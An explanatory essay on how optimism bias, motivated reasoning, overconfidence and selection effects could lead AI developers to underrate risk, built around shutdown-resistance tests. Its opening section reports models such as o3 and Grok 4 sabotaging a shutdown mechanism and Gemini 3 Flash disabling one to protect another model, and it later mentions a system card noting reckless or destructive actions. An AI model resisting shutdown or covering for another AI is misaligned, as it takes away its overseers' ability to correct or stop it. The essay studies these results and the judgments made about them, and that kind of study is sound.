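# Motivated reasoning and optimism bias in technology developers' risk judgments

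## What is being asked, and the terms used

The people who build a technology usually have to judge its dangers before anyone else can. Their risk judgment, meaning their estimate of how likely and how bad a harm from the technology is, may be sound. But psychologists have described several ways in which such estimates can underestimate the danger, among them directional motivated reasoning, optimism bias, the planning fallacy, the illusion of control and overconfidence. It is an open question which of these affect staff at frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and how much. These staff regularly have to interpret troubling model behavior, meaning something a model does in training, testing or use that might show a dangerous tendency but has other possible explanations. In September 2026 OpenAI alone disclosed six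 reports of unexpected or concerning behavior, according to ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026).

### One test result, three readings

Palisade Research, a group that studies risky behavior in AI models, gave several models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and kept working, sometimes even when the researchers had told it in advance to comply if a shutdown came.

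Suppose staff at an AI company get this result from their newest model three weeks before its planned release. They might conclude that training has given the model a general tendency to resist shutdown, which would be a reason to stop. They might instead blame the test. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue that a model given two conflicting instructions will waver between them whatever the subject, and that nobody would be alarmed if it wavered over which dessert to recommend. Or the staff might decide that the model lost track of one line in a long prompt, which would be an ordinary bug. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a spectrum from ordinary errors to lasting harmful goals and places the worst current cases in a grey area between the two.

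Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, faced nearly this situation with the company's own Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, the team reports reading the model's written reasoning and finding that, in much of it, Gemini treated the exercise as a puzzle that included the shutdown notice. The team then changed the prompt to state plainly that complying with shutdown took priority, and the sabotage stopped in Gemini and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The team concluded that unclear instructions were a simpler explanation than a drive to survive, though its results did not rule out such a drive.

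Critics replied in the comments that the model had still inferred that a shutdown would interfere with its task. They expected a more capable model to infer the same about many other tasks, including ones for which nobody had thought to add a clarifying line. Clearer wording also did not help in every case. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, which covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, found that resistance varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction. But stricter wording left some resistance in place in the Palisade tests described in Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, and Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97%. The argument continued in 2026, when a Berkeley–Santa Cruz team found Gemini 3 Flash disabling a shutdown mechanism to protect another model, with prompts that did not stress the importance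 of finishing a task, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*.

The innocent explanation, that the test's instructions were unclear, has experimental support. It is also the explanation a developer would prefer, which doesn't make it wrong. The DeepMind team ran an experiment that would have refuted it if the sabotage had continued under clear instructions. But an outsider who hears only that "the test was unclear" cannot tell how far that conclusion rests on the evidence rather than the developer's preference.

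### The five mechanisms

Directional motivated reasoning means weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard account. People with an accuracy goal use the reasoning they consider most appropriate, while people with a directional goal use the reasoning most likely to yield the answer they want. They search their memory for facts and rules that favor that answer, and they adopt it only if they can build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer. They don't notice that the search was one-sided. After the shutdown test, an engineer who wants the release to go ahead might spend the afternoon listing ways the test could be faulty, find three good ones, and never consider that it might have been sound. An engineer who searches this way will find plenty to list, because troubling model behavior by definition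 has other possible explanations.

Optimism bias means expecting better outcomes for oneself or one's project than the evidence supports. Researchers measure it by comparing people's forecasts for themselves either with their forecasts for similar people or with an objective standard, such as what later happened. It differs from a cheerful temperament, which need not involve any mistake. In the example, the team assumes before opening the logs that a dangerous tendency is something found in other companies' models rather than its own.

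The planning fallacy is the narrower error of underestimating the time or cost of one's own project despite knowing that similar projects overran. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) take the term from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky and ask how people can stay optimistic despite this knowledge. They answer that it is partly because people attribute each past delay to something external and temporary. For example, an academic who never finishes the work planned for the weekend might blame visiting in-laws, and expect to finish this weekend because they are away. Similarly, the AI team might promise to train the sabotage out of the model in two weeks, although its last three fixes of this kind each took more than a month.

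In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting a probability of personal success "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer predicted that people playing games of chance would become too confident when the games borrowed features from games of skill, such as choice, familiarity and competition. As everyday examples, Clark and Wohl (2021) say that most people would rather pick their own lottery numbers, and would press a lift's "door close" button even when they know it is disconnected. The term is also used more widely for any overestimate of one's influence over an outcome. A release manager shows the illusion if they are sure that staff could halt a model in an emergency because staff have rehearsed the procedure, when nobody has tried it on a model that resists. Real safeguards do give some control, so the error is overestimating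 how much. For example, OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* states that the company's monitor for AI agents can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, and that a flag means the actions need review but does not establish that the agent went against its instructions.

Overconfidence is a name for three errors, which Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), separated because earlier research had tended to run them together:

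- Overestimation is overrating one's own performance, like a student who believes he got five quiz answers right when he got three. The AI staff might overrate their skill at working out from the logs why the model acted as it did.
- Overplacement is overrating one's rank among others. The staff might take it for granted that they would catch a dangerous model sooner than a rival's team would.
- Overprecision is overrating the precision of one's beliefs, for instance by giving too narrow a range for the length of the Nile. The staff might call themselves 99% sure that the test was faulty on evidence that supports 70%.

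These don't rise and fall together. Moore and Healy found that on hard tasks, people overrate their own scores yet believe they did worse than others. Moore and Healy also treat the illusion of control and the planning fallacy as areas where overestimation occurs, so the five terms overlap, and one remark in a meeting may be an instance of two or three. All five can also push people towards alarm. Summerfield and colleagues warn that safety researchers, most of whom are in the field because they worry about AI, may over-interpret signs of "rogue" behavior.

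### Where each one enters the estimate

A short calculation with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, shows how these errors affect a risk judgment. Suppose the staff begin with a 10% probability that the dangerous tendency is real. The figure is only an illustration, but a starting point near zero would be hard to defend, because Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published account of a model's testing) rated its Mythos 5 model as more aligned than other developers' models and still reported that it sometimes took reckless or destructive actions.

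The arithmetic is easiest with odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the tendency is real than if it is not. If a model with the tendency would sabotage the shutdown in 80% of such tests, and a model without it would do so in 20% because of confusing instructions or bugs, the ratio is 4. Multiplying the odds by 4 gives 4 to 9, which is a probability of 4/13, or about 31%.

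A colleague starts from the same 10% but has talked himself into the view that confusing instructions would produce sabotage in more than half of harmless models. His ratio is therefore only 1.5, which makes his odds 1.5 to 9, or about 14%. After one observation, the two are 17 points apart and could still agree to run more tests. But after three independent observations of the same strength, the first reader has multiplied the odds by 4 three times, giving 64 to 9, or about 88%, while the colleague's odds are about 3.4 to 9, or 27%.

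| Reader | Starting probability | Likelihood ratio used | After one observation | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the evidence full weight | 10% | 4 | 31% | 88% |
| Discounts each observation | 10% | 1.5 | 14% | 27% |
| Starts lower, gives full weight | 4% | 4 | 14% | 73% |

Directional motivated reasoning mainly affects the likelihood ratio. Optimism bias would lower the starting probability, as for the reader in the bottom row, but so would an honest and well-founded belief that such tendencies are rare. After one observation the two lower rows are identical. Research on motivated reasoning has long faced a similar objection. Kunda recounts that critics in the 1970s held that self-serving conclusions could follow from people's prior beliefs without any motive, and that any given study would fit either explanation. The right-hand column suggests a partial way to tell the two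 apart, since repeated evidence pulls up a reader who merely starts low much faster than one who discounts it each time. The observations need to be independent, though, because a thousand runs of one badly worded test share the same flaw, and a skeptic may fairly count them as little more than one observation.

Overprecision does the most harm when someone's initial estimate is close to 0% or 100%. Someone who starts at 0.1%, certain that the company's training methods could not produce such a tendency, will reach only 6% after the same three observations that raised the first reader's estimate to 88%.

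Discounting a surprising result can be reasonable. Moore and Healy describe a quiz taker who feels that she got everything right, but then thinks there must have been some trick questions. Her feeling is a noisy signal, so her best estimate lies between the score she expected beforehand and the score she feels she earned. The noisier the signal, the closer her estimate should be to the score she expected. If the shutdown test is as confusing as the colleague believes, 1.5 is the correct likelihood ratio and 14% is the correct answer. Discounting becomes bias when the size of the discount depends on whether the reader likes the conclusion. For example, a team applies two different likelihood ratios to the same test if it accepts a good result, then a month later dismisses a bad one because the test is artificial.

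A risk judgment also covers what happens if the tendency is real, and the other mechanisms affect this later part. Suppose that everyone accepts the 31%, and that the staff believe their monitoring has a 10% chance of missing the behavior and the fix has a 10% chance of not being ready by the release. They would then put the chance of releasing a model with the tendency, unfixed and unnoticed, at about 0.3%. If the monitoring in fact misses half of such cases and fixes of this kind are late 60% of the time, the chance is about 9%. The staff have overrated their monitoring (an illusion of control) and underestimated delays (a planning fallacy), which together make the danger look thirty times smaller even though everyone agrees on what the test showed.

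### What can look like bias from outside

If the company releases the model on schedule and the model later resists a shutdown on a customer's system, the staff may have released it because they believed what they wanted to believe, but at least three other explanations would fit the same release.

The staff may have made an honest error. A team that weighs the evidence properly, finds a 31% chance that the test was sound, and goes ahead on the assumption that it was faulty will be wrong about three times in ten even without bias, so a single bad outcome proves little. Stronger evidence of bias would be errors in the same direction over many cases, or a difference in judgment between people who have a stake in the answer and people who read the same evidence without one.

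They may also have deliberately traded safety for speed, without any distortion in their beliefs. In that case, they put the probability at 31%, said so in private, and released the model because a delay would have lost them their lead. Telling such a trade from a bias requires some record of what people believed, which companies rarely publish. Research on large construction projects has the same difficulty. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters may knowingly present optimistic estimates to win approval, and they turned to everyday tasks partly because optimistic forecasts occur there too, without deceit.

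The concern may also never have reached the person deciding. The tester wrote up the sabotage as possibly serious, a manager's summary called it a known issue with the test, and the executive who approved the release never learned there was a decision to make. Each of them may have reasoned well from the information they had. These histories can also combine, since the manager's summary may have been motivated reasoning. They still need separating where the record allows, because they call for different remedies. Training in judgment would not help an executive who never saw the result. That problem calls for a better reporting line, which would not prevent a deliberate trade.

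### Four questions for the evidence

Research on these mechanisms ranges from 1970s studies using card games to inquiries into lost spacecraft, and very little of it concerns AI. Four questions help to sort it: does the effect exist, does it occur in professionals, does it apply to judgments about risks to other people, and has anyone observed it in AI company staff?

Some of the best-known effects are less settled than their fame may suggest. They rest on small early experiments, and later researchers have not always obtained the same result or accepted the original explanation. Many of the participants were also students, so claims about professionals need separate evidence. Buehler and colleagues, for example, began with 37 psychology students predicting when they would hand in their theses. An engineer with years of feedback on similar problems might judge more accurately, or might only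 be better at justifying a conclusion.

The question about risks to others is easier to overlook. Langer's lottery players judged their own chances of winning, and in much of the research on optimism bias, people judge their own health or prospects. If a company misjudges a model, much of the harm may fall on people outside the company. Concern for those people might make staff more careful than they would be about risks to themselves, or distance from them might make staff less careful. Studies of how people judge their own prospects can't settle which.

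Direct evidence from AI company staff would be the most useful. But a finding that staff see less danger than outsiders do would not show whether the job had changed their minds or whether more worried people had left or never applied (a selection effect).

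## Theories of why developers might underrate risk

Psychologists and economists have explained in some detail how a stake in a technology can change what people believe about its dangers, and how selection can make its builders look biased even if nobody's beliefs have changed. Most of them were thinking of factory workers or bankers rather than technology developers.

### The limits of wishful thinking

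Kunda argues that people can believe what they wish only if they can build a persuasive case for it, and that otherwise they accept the unwelcome conclusion. One sign of this limit is that wishes tend to shift beliefs without overturning them. In a well-known 1959 experiment, people who had agreed to tell someone that a dull task was great fun later rated it 1.35 on a scale that ran up to 5. They had come to like the task more, but far less than their words implied.

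The same wish should therefore distort judgment more when the evidence is ambiguous. If a model copied itself to an outside server in every one of 200 clean runs, even an engineer who badly wanted to release it would find the result hard to explain away. That engineer could explain away the shutdown test result much more easily, because the test included conflicting instructions.

Evidence can be ambiguous in this sense even when there is a lot of it. Kunda cites a study in which men who knew only trivial things about a woman, such as her tastes in food and colors, did not rate her as more likable when they expected to date her. In studies with fuller descriptions, people did come to like the person they expected to meet. Likewise, a bare "pass" or "fail" may leave less room for motivated interpretation than forty pages of logs.

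Kunda suspected in 1990 that wanting to be accurate could make people more biased when they also want a particular answer, because they put the extra effort into building a better case for it. Nobody had seriously tested this at the time. If Kunda was right, it would matter at AI companies, where the people who examine troubling model behavior are skilled and know that a mistake could have serious consequences.

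This theory assumes the wish exists. It doesn't explain why a false belief would be worth having, or what happens when everyone in an office shares the wish. Economists have tried to answer both questions.

### Workers who come to believe a dangerous job is safe

George Akerlof and William Dickens published an early model in 1982, about workers in hazardous industries. It draws on the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs about themselves. For example, people who think of themselves as sensible may feel it after accepting a dangerous job.

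*Managing Dissonance in the Iron Triangle* (FEE, 1996), an essay on the theory, describes a worker who takes a dangerous job because it pays more. Thinking about the danger every day is unpleasant, so the worker settles on a lower estimate of it. When safety equipment later comes on the market, the worker doesn't buy it because he or she now believes the job is safe.

Suppose an accident would cost the worker $100,000 and has a 2% chance of happening each year. In the second year, equipment that prevents it goes on sale for $1,200. The accident costs $2,000 a year on average, so buying the equipment would save $800. But a worker who has come to believe that the chance is 1% expects an average cost of only $1,000 and doesn't buy it. The false belief has cost $800, but if a first year free of worry was worth more than that, the worker is still better off. According to the summary on the economics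 site Econlib, fully rational agents can in this way deliberately choose to be irrational. Yang (2025) describes the result less starkly, saying that people who choose high-risk industries may gradually become desensitized to the danger and care less about safety regulations.

For an AI developer, the equivalent of safety equipment might be another month of testing. But much of the harm from an accident could fall on strangers. In that case, a false belief would do developers less harm, but they would also have less to fear and so less reason to want the false belief, unless guilt took the place of fear. It is therefore unclear whether they would deceive themselves more or less than Akerlof and Dickens's workers. In the model, people can also adopt whatever belief suits them, whereas Kunda's evidence suggests that they would need some grounds for it.

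### When denial spreads and when it dies out

Bénabou (2013), in *Groupthink*, asked how the choice that Akerlof and Dickens's worker makes alone changes when colleagues face it too. In his model, members of a group work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. If the news is bad, each person either accepts it and stops putting in effort, or denies it and carries on. Denial is pleasant for a while, because people enjoy looking forward to success and dread failure, but it leads them to put effort into a project that isn't worth it.

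Colleagues' reactions affect this trade-off. Suppose a bank's staff keep issuing ordinary mortgages after signs of a mild recession. The loans still make some money, so each employee benefits from the others' optimism. That makes the bad news less painful to accept, and denial tends to die out. If the staff instead keep accumulating risky securities that could bankrupt the bank, their denial makes everyone's prospects worse. The truth becomes more painful to accept, so denial becomes more tempting and spreads, an effect Bénabou calls "Mutually Assured Delusion".

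A group can settle into either shared realism or shared denial if

(1 − q)(H − L) < (1 − α)(−L)

Here q is the probability of good news, and H and L are the value of the group's effort after good and bad news. α is the share of each person's payoff that depends on their own effort, and 1 − α is the share that depends on everyone else's. L must be negative, meaning that carrying on after bad news does harm. The left-hand side is the gap between good and bad prospects multiplied by the chance of bad news, which represents the temptation to believe in the project whatever the others do. The right-hand side is the loss that colleagues inflict on each person by carrying on. Denial can sustain itself when the damage from other people's denial is large compared with that temptation.

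For example, let good news have a 90% chance, H be 10, L be −6 and α be 0.2. The left-hand side is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 and the right-hand side is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, so the condition holds. Suppose also that effort costs 1, that denial itself costs nothing, and that the pleasure or dread of looking ahead counts for a fifth as much as the outcome. One person's payoffs after bad news are then:

| | Accepts the news | Denies the news |
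|---|---|---|
| Colleagues accept it | 0 | −0.2 |
| Colleagues deny it | −5.76 | −5.32 |

Both rows describe the same person with the same evidence. Among realists, a person who denied the news would gain 2 in pleasant anticipation but lose 1 in effort and 1.2 from its results, so realism is slightly better. Among deniers, a realist loses 4.8 through the colleagues' mistakes and 0.96 in dread, for a total loss of 5.76. A denier loses 7 in effort and damage but gets back 1.68 in hope, for a net loss of 5.32, so denial is slightly better.

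Two companies with similar staff and the same test result could therefore reach opposite views of it. In this example, that can happen only in a narrow range, when looking ahead counts for between about 0.17 and 0.22 of the outcome. Below that range the group would always end up realistic, and above it the group would always end up in denial.

Bénabou also argues that staff tend to adopt their manager's realism or denial, because a manager's mistakes usually hurt the staff more than their mistakes hurt the manager. A group at risk of harmful denial would do well to protect dissenters in advance, for instance with whistleblower rules, because once bad news has arrived and people have committed themselves, they may refuse to listen to anyone who repeats it. Such denial is most likely in ventures that combine a new and complex technology with a good chance of profit and a small chance of disaster,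 and whose members can't easily leave.

Much of that description fits a frontier AI company, but two parts are doubtful. Skilled AI researchers can usually find other work, although they may stay to avoid forfeiting shares. The disaster must also hurt the staff or people they care about, so contagious denial is more likely among staff who would be distressed by a catastrophe than among those who wouldn't.

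When Bénabou wrote, nobody had formally studied motivated thinking across a whole firm. Some of his best evidence comes from the financial crisis of 2008. Mid-level managers who turned mortgages into securities were more likely than property lawyers or analysts covering other industries to buy a house at the peak of the market. They were also slower to sell as prices fell. Since they risked their own money, they probably believed in the housing market and weren't just promoting it. But people who already believed in it may have been more likely to take mortgage jobs.

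### The same pattern from honest estimates

Another economist, Eric Van den Steen, showed in 2004 how people can become too optimistic without wanting to be. Suppose that five equally competent developers each estimate the chance that a planned technology will cause serious harm, and that none of them prefers a particular answer. Their estimates are 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16%. These average 10%, which is the true figure, so the group as a whole is unbiased.

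Each developer will build the technology only if their own estimate of the risk is below 8%. The two developers with estimates of 4% and 7% go ahead. Their average estimate is 5.5%, little more than half the true risk. An outsider who surveyed only the builders would find that they underrate the risk, and might well attribute this to wishful thinking.

A single engineer choosing among several projects can underestimate the risk of the chosen one, even when the estimates are honest. If five designs each carry a 10% risk, but the engineer's estimates vary and the lowest is 4%, the engineer will choose the design that seems to carry 4%, which is the one whose risk they have underestimated most.

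The builders could correct for this. A developer who puts the risk at 4%, then learns that three equally competent people looked at the project and declined to build it, has good reason to raise that estimate towards 10%. In Van den Steen's account, developers don't make this correction, because people start from different beliefs and each thinks the others are mistaken.

Hiring can entrench the gap. Bénabou summarizes a 2005 model by Van den Steen in which managers with a strong vision attract employees who already share it. In the example, nobody whose risk estimate was 10% or above would apply to the company that the first two developers founded. New staff would find that all their colleagues agreed with them, and might take this as independent confirmation even though the hiring had guaranteed the agreement.

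Departures can make a company appear to discount evidence. Suppose a troubling test result leads both founders to raise their estimates by three percentage points, to 7% and 10%. The founder at 10% is now above the limit and resigns. The company's average rises only 1.5 points, from 5.5% to 7%, although each founder's estimate rose by 3.

Selection can also work in the opposite direction, because some people join a company to make its technology safer. If the developer at 16% had joined the original two for that reason, the three would have averaged 9%, close to the truth. Whether the new developer made the technology safer would depend on who decided about releases.

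### Arguments about AI developers

Several writers on AI safety have applied these ideas to AI developers, drawing more on the psychology than on the economics. None of them measured bias among AI company staff, so each argument depends on how well findings about other people apply to AI developers.

In 2018, one writer drafted a list of biases that could affect developers' judgments of risk. The writer reasoned that developers would have to rely on intuition, which is open to bias, because no tested science existed for judging whether an advanced AI system was under control. The list included the illusion of control, optimism bias, insensitivity to the scale of a harm, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar, and escalation of commitment, which means putting more into a failing course of action. The writer favored effects that had held up in many experiments. One review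 of the illusion of control covered 53 experiments, and one on familiarity covered 208.

Escalation of commitment is the easiest theory to extend to AI developers, because researchers have found it in software teams. Familiarity is harder to extend, because growing to like a system isn't the same as judging it safe. On optimism bias, the writer argued that the worst AI catastrophes would kill the developers too, which makes them a personal risk like those that psychologists have studied. But many of those studies ask whether people think they are less likely than their peers to get cancer or divorce, and in a catastrophe that killed everyone, no one would fare better than their peers. The bias might still carry over as a belief that one's own system is safer than other companies' systems, which the writer also mentioned.

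Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) cover about twenty biases, chosen because they seemed relevant to AI safety. For most, they describe how the bias might affect developers, policymakers or the public, and suggest experiments to test whether it does. For example, they cite research that links the illusion of control to poor results among financial traders and finds the illusion stronger under stress and competition. They infer that developers racing to release a product may overestimate how predictable it is, and so test it too little. They also suggest that developers may avoid information that would show a project to be less safe than they had hoped.

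Both suggestions are plausible, but they remain hypotheses. The effect could be stronger or weaker in AI than in trading, because a trader with a false sense of control soon sees losses, while an AI developer might go years without a visible failure. Some biases on the list could also make people overrate the danger. Davies and Roy-Stang note that films about killer robots and repeated headlines about doom could have this effect. They draw no general conclusion about optimism, because it coexists with pessimism and both vary widely between people.

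One writer makes a more ambitious argument, which combines motivated reasoning with confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes. Bias can enter when people frame a question, select evidence, evaluate it and remember it, and again at each stage when they rely on biased colleagues. The writer roughly estimates that, for someone who selects evidence carefully, the four stages distort the odds by factors of 1.25, 1.1, 1.12 and 1.1. The influence of colleagues distorts them by the same amount again, for a total factor of about 2.9. The writer then cuts this to 2.3 because the biases won't all push the same way. That would turn a justified belief of 50% into one of about 70%.

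Small biases may well build up over a long chain of judgments, but the numbers are mostly guesswork, as the writer stresses. Experiments only loosely support some of the factors for individuals, and the factors for colleagues are copied from those. If people rate a piece of evidence 12% higher because they like its conclusion, their odds don't necessarily shift by 12% more. The calculation also doesn't establish the direction of the bias, since it would equally take a worried researcher from 50% to 70% confidence that the model is dangerous. Concluding that AI staff lean towards "safe" requires the further assumption that most of them want the model to be safe enough to release.

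The same writer makes a stronger argument about feedback. Experts develop reliable intuitions in fields such as chess and firefighting, where they practice often and soon find out whether they were right. People judging the long-term dangers of AI get little or no such feedback, so they have few chances to discover their own biases.

The last argument is that a company could release a dangerous technology even if no one there held a biased belief. A company that cared only about money would regard the end of the world as no worse than bankruptcy, because it would lose everything either way. If a delay carried a 20% risk of bankruptcy and a release carried a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would choose the release. The release might go ahead even if every employee preferred the delay. The company may have hired people who don't worry or don't speak up, or very few people may know how large the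 risk is. Managers can replace a lone objector, and objectors may find it hard to act together. None of this has to be deliberate, since competition could favor companies that happen to work this way.

The writer presented this argument as a possibility and asked people with inside knowledge how far it was true. The replies were anecdotal. An OpenAI employee said that many people who worry about extinction refuse to join the company, and that others leave because they feel sidelined or stressed. The employee knew of only one person whom the company had arguably fired for acting on such worries. If that is typical, selection matters more than the punishment of dissent. Another reply was that staff often defend a risky course by arguing that a less responsible company would otherwise gain power. People at several rival companies apparently believe that their own employer is the more responsible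 one. Some may be right, but they can't all be, so this looks like overplacement.

### Telling motivated belief from selection

A one-time survey can't separate motivated belief from selection, but the two explanations predict different patterns in the same person's risk judgments over time, or when that person's stake in the answer changes.

| What to observe | If wanting an answer changes beliefs | If only selection is at work |
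|---|---|---|
| Estimates of risk before and after joining | Fall after joining | Low before joining, then steady |
| People who leave | Estimates rise after they leave | Estimates were above their colleagues' before they left |
| One test log, labeled at random as the company's own or a rival's | Staff read it more leniently as their own | Staff read it the same way |
| Good and bad results of equal strength | Bad results move people less | Both move people equally |
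| A team gets a new manager | Its members' estimates shift towards the manager's | Estimates stay put, but some members leave |

Most of these results could have explanations other than bias. Staff might lower their risk estimates after joining a company because they learn about safeguards that outsiders don't know about. They might also read their own company's log leniently because they know that its tests often raise false alarms. Researchers could check for this by relabeling a reassuring log as well, since someone who distrusts the company's tests in general should discount its good results too.

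Ambiguity is central to Kunda's theory, but it is a poor way to separate the explanations, because both predict that the gap between builders and everyone else should shrink as the evidence improves. Unclear evidence gives a motivated reader more room to reach the preferred conclusion, and it also makes honest estimates scatter more widely, which strengthens selection. If the five developers had clearer evidence and estimated 7, 8.5, 10, 11.5 and 13%, only the first would build. That developer's estimate would be 3 points too low, compared with 4.5 for the original pair.

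The surest way to rule out selection is to assign the stake at random, so that people with a stake don't differ beforehand from people without one. AI companies won't hire at random, but psychologists can randomly assign smaller stakes in a laboratory.

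## Experiments on motivated reasoning

When experimenters randomly assign people a stake, selection cannot explain why they draw different conclusions from the same evidence. By the 1970s, critics had objected that people's prior beliefs might still explain the difference.

### An unwelcome medical result

Peter Ditto and David Lopez ran one of the best-known of these experiments in 1992. Its participants were in much the same position as a developer who has just received a troubling test result. According to Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, the researchers told participants they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency, and had them put a drop of saliva on a test strip and wait. Some believed the strip would turn green if they were ill, and others that it would turn green if they were healthy. The strip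 was ordinary paper that never changed color. People who took an unchanged strip to mean illness watched it longer before accepting the result, and more of them tested themselves again.

They may have done this because they wanted to be healthy. But most people also expect to be healthy, so a result that points to illness is surprising as well as unwelcome, and it is sensible to recheck a surprising result.

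Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, make a general version of this objection to two standard designs in research on political reasoning. In one, participants read about the same research method, but the experimenter randomly varies whether the reported conclusion suits their politics. In the other, the information stays the same and the experimenter varies which party endorses it. Both designs change whether readers like what they read, but they also change other things that affect reasoning, such as how well the conclusion fits what readers already believed.

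An engineer's prior beliefs can reasonably affect how much she trusts a test. Suppose she is 90% sure that a model is safe and reads the result of an unfamiliar test. She thinks the test is equally likely to be sound, meaning it gives the right answer 90% of the time, or worthless, meaning its answer is a coin toss. She would expect a sound test to report "safe" 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) and a worthless one to do so 50% of the time. A "safe" result should therefore raise her confidence that the test is sound from 50% to 82/(82 + 50), or 62%. She would expect a "dangerous" result from a sound test 18% of the time and from a worthless one 50% of the time, so that result should lower her confidence to 18/(18 + 50), or 26%.

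An engineer who starts out 10% sure that a model is dangerous should trust a test more when it finds the model safe than when it finds it dangerous, and a colleague who starts out 90% sure should do the reverse. Even if neither cares what the answer is, an experimenter who saw only their ratings would find that each trusted the test when it agreed with them and doubted it when it didn't, which is the usual evidence for motivated reasoning. So a team that accepts a test when the result is reassuring and later questions the same test when the result is bad has not necessarily reasoned badly. It has reasoned badly if the bad result barely changes its estimate of the danger. The engineer is right to doubt a "dangerous" result, but it should still double her estimate, from 10% to about 21%.

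This objection limits what a large body of research can show. A 2019 meta-analysis by Ditto and colleagues, which statistically pooled many experiments, found that American liberals and conservatives favored politically congenial information to a similar degree. The experiments typically gave people matching information with either a congenial or an uncongenial conclusion. Pooling them shows that the pattern is common but not what causes it, because averaging reduces random noise without correcting any flaw the experiments share.

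Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, tried to separate the two explanations. They gave people real arguments about American ballot propositions, along with endorsements from politicians of either party. People found arguments more persuasive when they fitted their existing views, and an endorsement from their own party influenced them more than twice as much as an argument did. But a person who sincerely thinks their party backs good policies would react the same way.

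Little and Nunnari therefore also varied whether the endorsement came before or after the arguments. The order should not affect the views of someone who is simply learning, but it could matter to someone who wants their party to be right, because they could dismiss the opposing arguments only after learning which side the party was on. The order made no difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out a substantial effect.

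That result weakens the case for motivated reasoning in politics, where people have firm opinions before the experiment begins. Michael Thaler accounted for those opinions in an experiment published in 2024, which Little and Nunnari describe. He asked people for a guess that they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message saying that the truth was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether the message was true. Since they had considered both equally likely, neither message should have seemed more credible, but people still tended to trust the one they preferred.

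### Shocks, losses and payment for accuracy

A simpler design still uses a question on which nobody has an opinion. Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024), in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, attached an electrode to the wrists of 60 people at the University of Amsterdam, showed them a striped pattern for 150 milliseconds, and asked whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, participants learned which tilt was dangerous. If that tilt appeared, they had a one-in-three chance of a painful shock within the next eight seconds. Their answer did not affect the shock, and they earned money for accuracy, so the best strategy was to report what they saw.

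Participants recognized the pattern about four percentage points less often when its tilt was the one linked to the shock. The experimenters kept switching which tilt that was, so a habit of seeing left tilts could not have produced the gap. A prior belief could not have produced it either, because both tilts were equally likely. Three online experiments then replaced the shock with the threat of losing money.

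| Task | Participants | Threat | Loss of accuracy when the pattern was threatening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge one tilted pattern | 60 | Electric shock | 4.1 points |
| Judge one tilted pattern | 221 | Losing money | 16.5 points |
| Combine eight tilted patterns | 426 | Losing money | 4.3 points |
| Say whether most dots are red or blue | 407 | Losing money | 8.5 points |

Ambiguity made the bias worse in all four experiments, as Kunda's theory would predict. With the shocks, the gap was about 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and 8 points for the hardest.

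In the second experiment, Engelmann and colleagues raised the prize for correct answers from £0.10 to £8. People took longer to answer and reported concentrating harder, but the bias stayed at about 17 points. The pattern had already disappeared from the screen, so they could not use the extra time to examine it further.

The dot task was different because people had up to 40 seconds and could count the hundred dots. Those who always counted showed little sign of bias and were right 88% of the time, compared with 73% for those who never counted. A larger prize also reduced the bias among people who sometimes counted. Money seems to have reduced bias where it led people to gather better evidence.

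This is awkward for theories in which people weigh the comfort of a false belief against its cost, as Akerlof and Dickens's workers do. Engelmann and colleagues began with such a theory themselves. It predicted that the size of the bias, W, would be

W = 2σqZ / (M + 2λ)

In the formula, σ is how strongly a person feels dread, q is the chance of a shock after the dangerous pattern, Z is how bad the shock is, and M is the prize for accuracy. λ is the difficulty of fooling oneself, which rises as the evidence gets clearer. According to the formula, a larger prize should reduce the bias and a worse threat should increase it. But the prize had no reliable effect on its own. Raising the possible loss from £0.10 to £5 made people more anxious but increased the bias by only 2.7 points, which could have been chance. Of the three factors tested, only the clarity of the evidence affected the bias as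 predicted.

Engelmann and colleagues now suggest that people can deceive themselves freely up to a limit set by the evidence, but not beyond it. If so, making mistakes more expensive won't necessarily make people more realistic. Kunda suspected that a desire for accuracy might make bias worse. Larger prizes didn't have that effect in this experiment, although judging a tilt leaves little room for building an elaborate argument.

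In a fifth experiment, with 600 people, the effect appeared for losses but not for gains, which limits how far it can be applied to other settings. Half of the participants started with £16 and could lose it in steps of 50p, while the other half started with nothing and could gain the same amounts. Those facing losses showed an optimistic bias of about 14 points, and those hoping for gains showed a pessimistic bias of about 5 points. Fear of a loss may be a stronger motive than hope of a gain. Earlier laboratory studies, which mostly offered prizes, had produced mixed results. The bias also varied a good deal between people. Participants who were biased in half of the trials tended to be biased in the rest, and some leaned towards the outcome they feared.

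### Learning one's side before or after the evidence

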